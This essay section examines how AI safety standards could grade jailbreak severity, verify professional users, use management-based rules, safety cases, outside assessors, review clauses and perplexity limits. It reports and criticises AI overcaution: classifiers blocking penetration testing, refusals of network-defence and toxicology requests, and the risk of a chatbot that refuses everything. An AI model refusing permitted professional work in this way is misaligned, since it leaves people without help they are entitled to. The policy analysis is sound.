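A standard that counts every successful jailbreak as a failure gives developers a reason to block anything that resembles an attack. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that would instead grade a jailbreak by the harm it makes possible. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the one below (a hypothetical figure), one critical jailbreak would be as serious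 as 125 at CJS-1, the lowest harmful level.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many kinds of target or attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find the technique?

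A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow technique exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer could not quickly fix the problem.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same answer today would score zero because every scanner now detects the flaw.

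The scale might have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, but it would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic's account of the jailbreak implied a small capability gain, and the administration's implied a large one. With an agreed scale, both sides could have tested how much the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had. Anthropic has an interest in this approach because it would have supported Anthropic's position if its account was accurate.

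Comparing a model with existing tools also has a weakness. When one company releases a more dangerous model, that release raises the baseline, so a jailbreak of a rival's model adds less and scores lower. Several companies could become more permissive together without any of them recording a serious jailbreak. A developer that grades its own model could also lower the score by choosing a high baseline. Outside assessors could reduce this self-grading problem, but they would first need to show that they give the same jailbreak similar scores.

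### Verified access for professionals

Some requests, such as those for penetration testing, look the same whether they come from a criminal or a professional. Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and that it expects to keep blocking such requests until it can limit access to "known good actors". Verified access would make this possible by checking both before the conversation starts.

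The studies of refusals suggest that a user's permission or qualifications have to be checked outside the conversation. Models refused students' network-defence requests more often when the students said they had permission, and a prompt describing the user as a qualified biomedical researcher made little difference. Anyone can type such claims, so they are weak evidence.

Anthropic doesn't define a known good actor or say what proof it would require. An employer's confirmation would be easy for a bank's security team to get but hard for a student or an independent researcher. Nationality can exclude people too, as the export-control order on Fable 5 showed.

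A standard that measures refusals only among verified users would miss everyone who couldn't get verified. Suppose 1,000 toxicologists need a model and 400 pass verification. The model refuses 2% of requests from those 400 and 77% from the other 600. If each toxicologist makes the same number of requests, the refusal rate for all 1,000 is 47%, but a provider using this standard would report 2%. A fairer standard would also count rejected applicants and measure how long applicants wait.

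A criminal who steals or rents a verified account gets the unrestricted model, so a provider still has to monitor verified users.

### Rules about how a company manages safety

A regulator can also avoid setting a numerical threshold. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three approaches. A technology-based rule requires a company to install a particular technology, such as a safety classifier. A performance-based rule requires a result, such as refusing 95% of forbidden questions. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks, plan how to reduce them and follow the plan.

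Management-based rules may not set a numerical target, so they give a company less reason to distort its product to meet one. For example, a developer that found its main danger came from long conversations could work on those instead of training the model to refuse isolated questions. In a 2001 working paper, Coglianese and Lazer note that this approach shifts discretion over policy from the regulator to the company.

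Some evidence suggests that these rules work in practice. *Are management-based regulations effective* (2007) examined US state programmes that required factories to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing pollution. Factories under these rules cut their releases of toxic chemicals by more pounds than other factories did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. However, the states that adopted such rules may have differed from other states in other ways, and a total in pounds does not account for how toxic each chemical is.

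The study supports management-based rules as a way to reduce harm, but it doesn't show what happened to the factories' products. Factories can also weigh their emissions, while AI developers have no equally reliable measure of harm. A company could write a convincing plan, spend little on carrying it out and continue as before, which a regulator would find harder to detect than a missed threshold.

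### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's experience shows what can go wrong when a rule specifies a result only loosely. Layton recounts in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the country replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code, which took effect on 1 January 1993, to make building more innovative and efficient. Builders could choose their own methods if the finished building met the code's requirements.

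Many of the homes leaked. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives estimates ranging from that figure to NZ$33 billion. The highest assumes that 110,000 homes would each cost an average of NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes the failure partly to weak feedback. Local authorities applied the code separately and had no good way to pass on what they learned. The system also relied on insurance and lawsuits to identify and price bad building methods, but they failed to do so. People treated the chance of failure as a risk they could estimate, although nobody knew how some of the new methods would perform.

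A defender of the code argues in the trade magazine Building Today that no leaky building complied with it. The code's official sample designs barely covered walls and gave no useful guidance on windows. But the defender describes them as simple solutions for simple buildings, and says the people who wrote the code expected designers of anything more complicated to work from the performance requirements themselves. If this account is right, the requirements were sound but officials approved buildings that broke them. That still counts against the system, because a performance rule protects buyers only if somebody can tell in advance whether a design will meet it.

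According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the government replaced the code in 2004 with a more conservative system that was still performance-based. The EU AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate level" of accuracy could have a similar problem. Without a figure, a developer has more freedom to build a useful system, but neither the developer nor its customers can easily tell whether the system complies.

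### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. A test score can be part of the evidence, but the company has to explain why the score matters and what other risks remain. An assessor who accepts that argument has less reason to demand a perfect score on any one test.

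*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to list and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Suppose a developer says its model can't help make a biological weapon because the model failed a test of laboratory planning. The developer would have to justify the assumption that any model able to help would pass that test. If a model could help in some other way, failing the test shows very little. The developer would also have to justify its claims that it had considered every serious threat and that its testers had drawn out the model's full abilities.

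Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, outside experts would review these assumptions, and development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the experts found the justifications inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some assumptions about human misuse, but they currently see no way to justify several assumptions about AI systems that act on their own. Their rule could therefore prevent a company from developing a useful model that is in fact safe, if it were applied strictly to high-risk systems. They accept this drawback because they are concerned with catastrophic harm.

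Requiring providers to justify their assumptions could also help protect usefulness. A provider that reports a 2% false refusal rate, for example, could have to justify assuming that the test questions resemble what people ask, that the rate isn't much higher for any profession, and that responses other than refusals are helpful. Barnett and Thiergart don't propose this, and an ordinary safety case doesn't require it. A safety case alone doesn't protect usefulness, because it is easy to argue that a chatbot that refuses everything is safe.

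OpenAI has begun to use the method. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

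According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Their performance reviews would take into account the safety case and how any incidents were handled. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, these guidelines cover training but not model release, so they don't directly affect which requests a chatbot refuses.

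By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements delay model releases. Users therefore lose some usefulness while they wait, although they may later get a model that needs fewer restrictions. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay comes from safety cases.

### Whether regulators can enforce these rules

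An assessor can enforce a refusal threshold by counting answers, but judging a safety case requires someone who understands the system. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based rules involve regulators much more closely with companies, because regulators have to intervene at several stages and "good management" is ambiguous. In June, Hyperdimensional doubted that the US administration had the experts to write a good AI safety standard soon. Judging a long technical argument about a new model would require similar expertise.

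Without that expertise, a safety case can become paperwork. In *Building safety and risk*, Emily Harbottle, a consultant and former army pilot, writes that safety in British military aviation was once largely a paperwork exercise, with unclear lines of responsibility. A public inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft then led to an independent regulator and closer attention to the quality of safety cases. Harbottle still favours safety cases for tall residential buildings because she thinks a broad goal gives companies fewer loopholes than a detailed rule.

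Outside assessors can supply some of the missing expertise. In September 2026, California enacted two laws that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

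The arrangement limits what the assessors can reveal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Although thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors, the post argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

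Numerical thresholds also require expertise, but mostly to write the test. A regulator could have a few specialists write a good question bank, which less specialised assessors could then use to test hundreds of chatbots. This seems more realistic for ordinary products, while safety cases suit the few companies that build the most advanced models and can afford to prepare such cases. Under either approach, a regulator that cares about usefulness has to include it in the assessment.

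### Purpose clauses and scheduled review

A purpose clause states in the law itself what the rule is for. If a law says that a refusal threshold exists to prevent serious harm while keeping services useful, a court has a reason to reject the argument that a chatbot can comply by refusing everything. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends purpose clauses for compute thresholds that are likely to end up in court. It notes that these clauses have influenced important judgments, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. A developer could quote a vague clause to defend almost any choice, so a clause can support a measured limit but not replace it.

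Scheduled reviews let regulators update outdated thresholds. In 1991, US export controls defined a supercomputer as a computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised the threshold six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion. By then, people could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so raising the threshold was no longer enough. The government kept the same measure until 2006, and for nearly seven years the controls had little connection to their purpose.

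Reviewers therefore have to check whether the proxy still works, as well as whether the number is right. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* finds that US agencies often treat required reviews as box-checking, although reviews often work well in other countries. Gasser and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive in the form of a sunset clause, which makes a benchmark invalid unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should. They would look for warning signs such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or that improve while results in real use do not.

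Reviews can also tighten a standard's usefulness requirements. If better classifiers make a 1% false refusal rate easy to achieve, a regulator could lower the limit from 5% without asking developers to accept more harm. But frequent changes make planning harder, and a company that expects a tighter limit next year may hold back an improvement this year.

Companies have made review part of their own policies. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and it assesses its overall framework at least once a year. This schedule ensures regular review, but the company still decides what to change.

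OpenAI's leaders have also proposed adjustable limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set limit. Society could revise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grew. OpenAI would base them on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

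perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × (sum of ln *p*)],

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next, and *N* is the number of those words. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. At one in two, the perplexity is 2, so a lower figure means better prediction.

Perplexity measures general ability rather than danger, so a limit on it would apply to a model's useful skills as much as its harmful ones. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the limit. OpenAI published its own models' figures to encourage a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code,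 and outsiders can't verify them.
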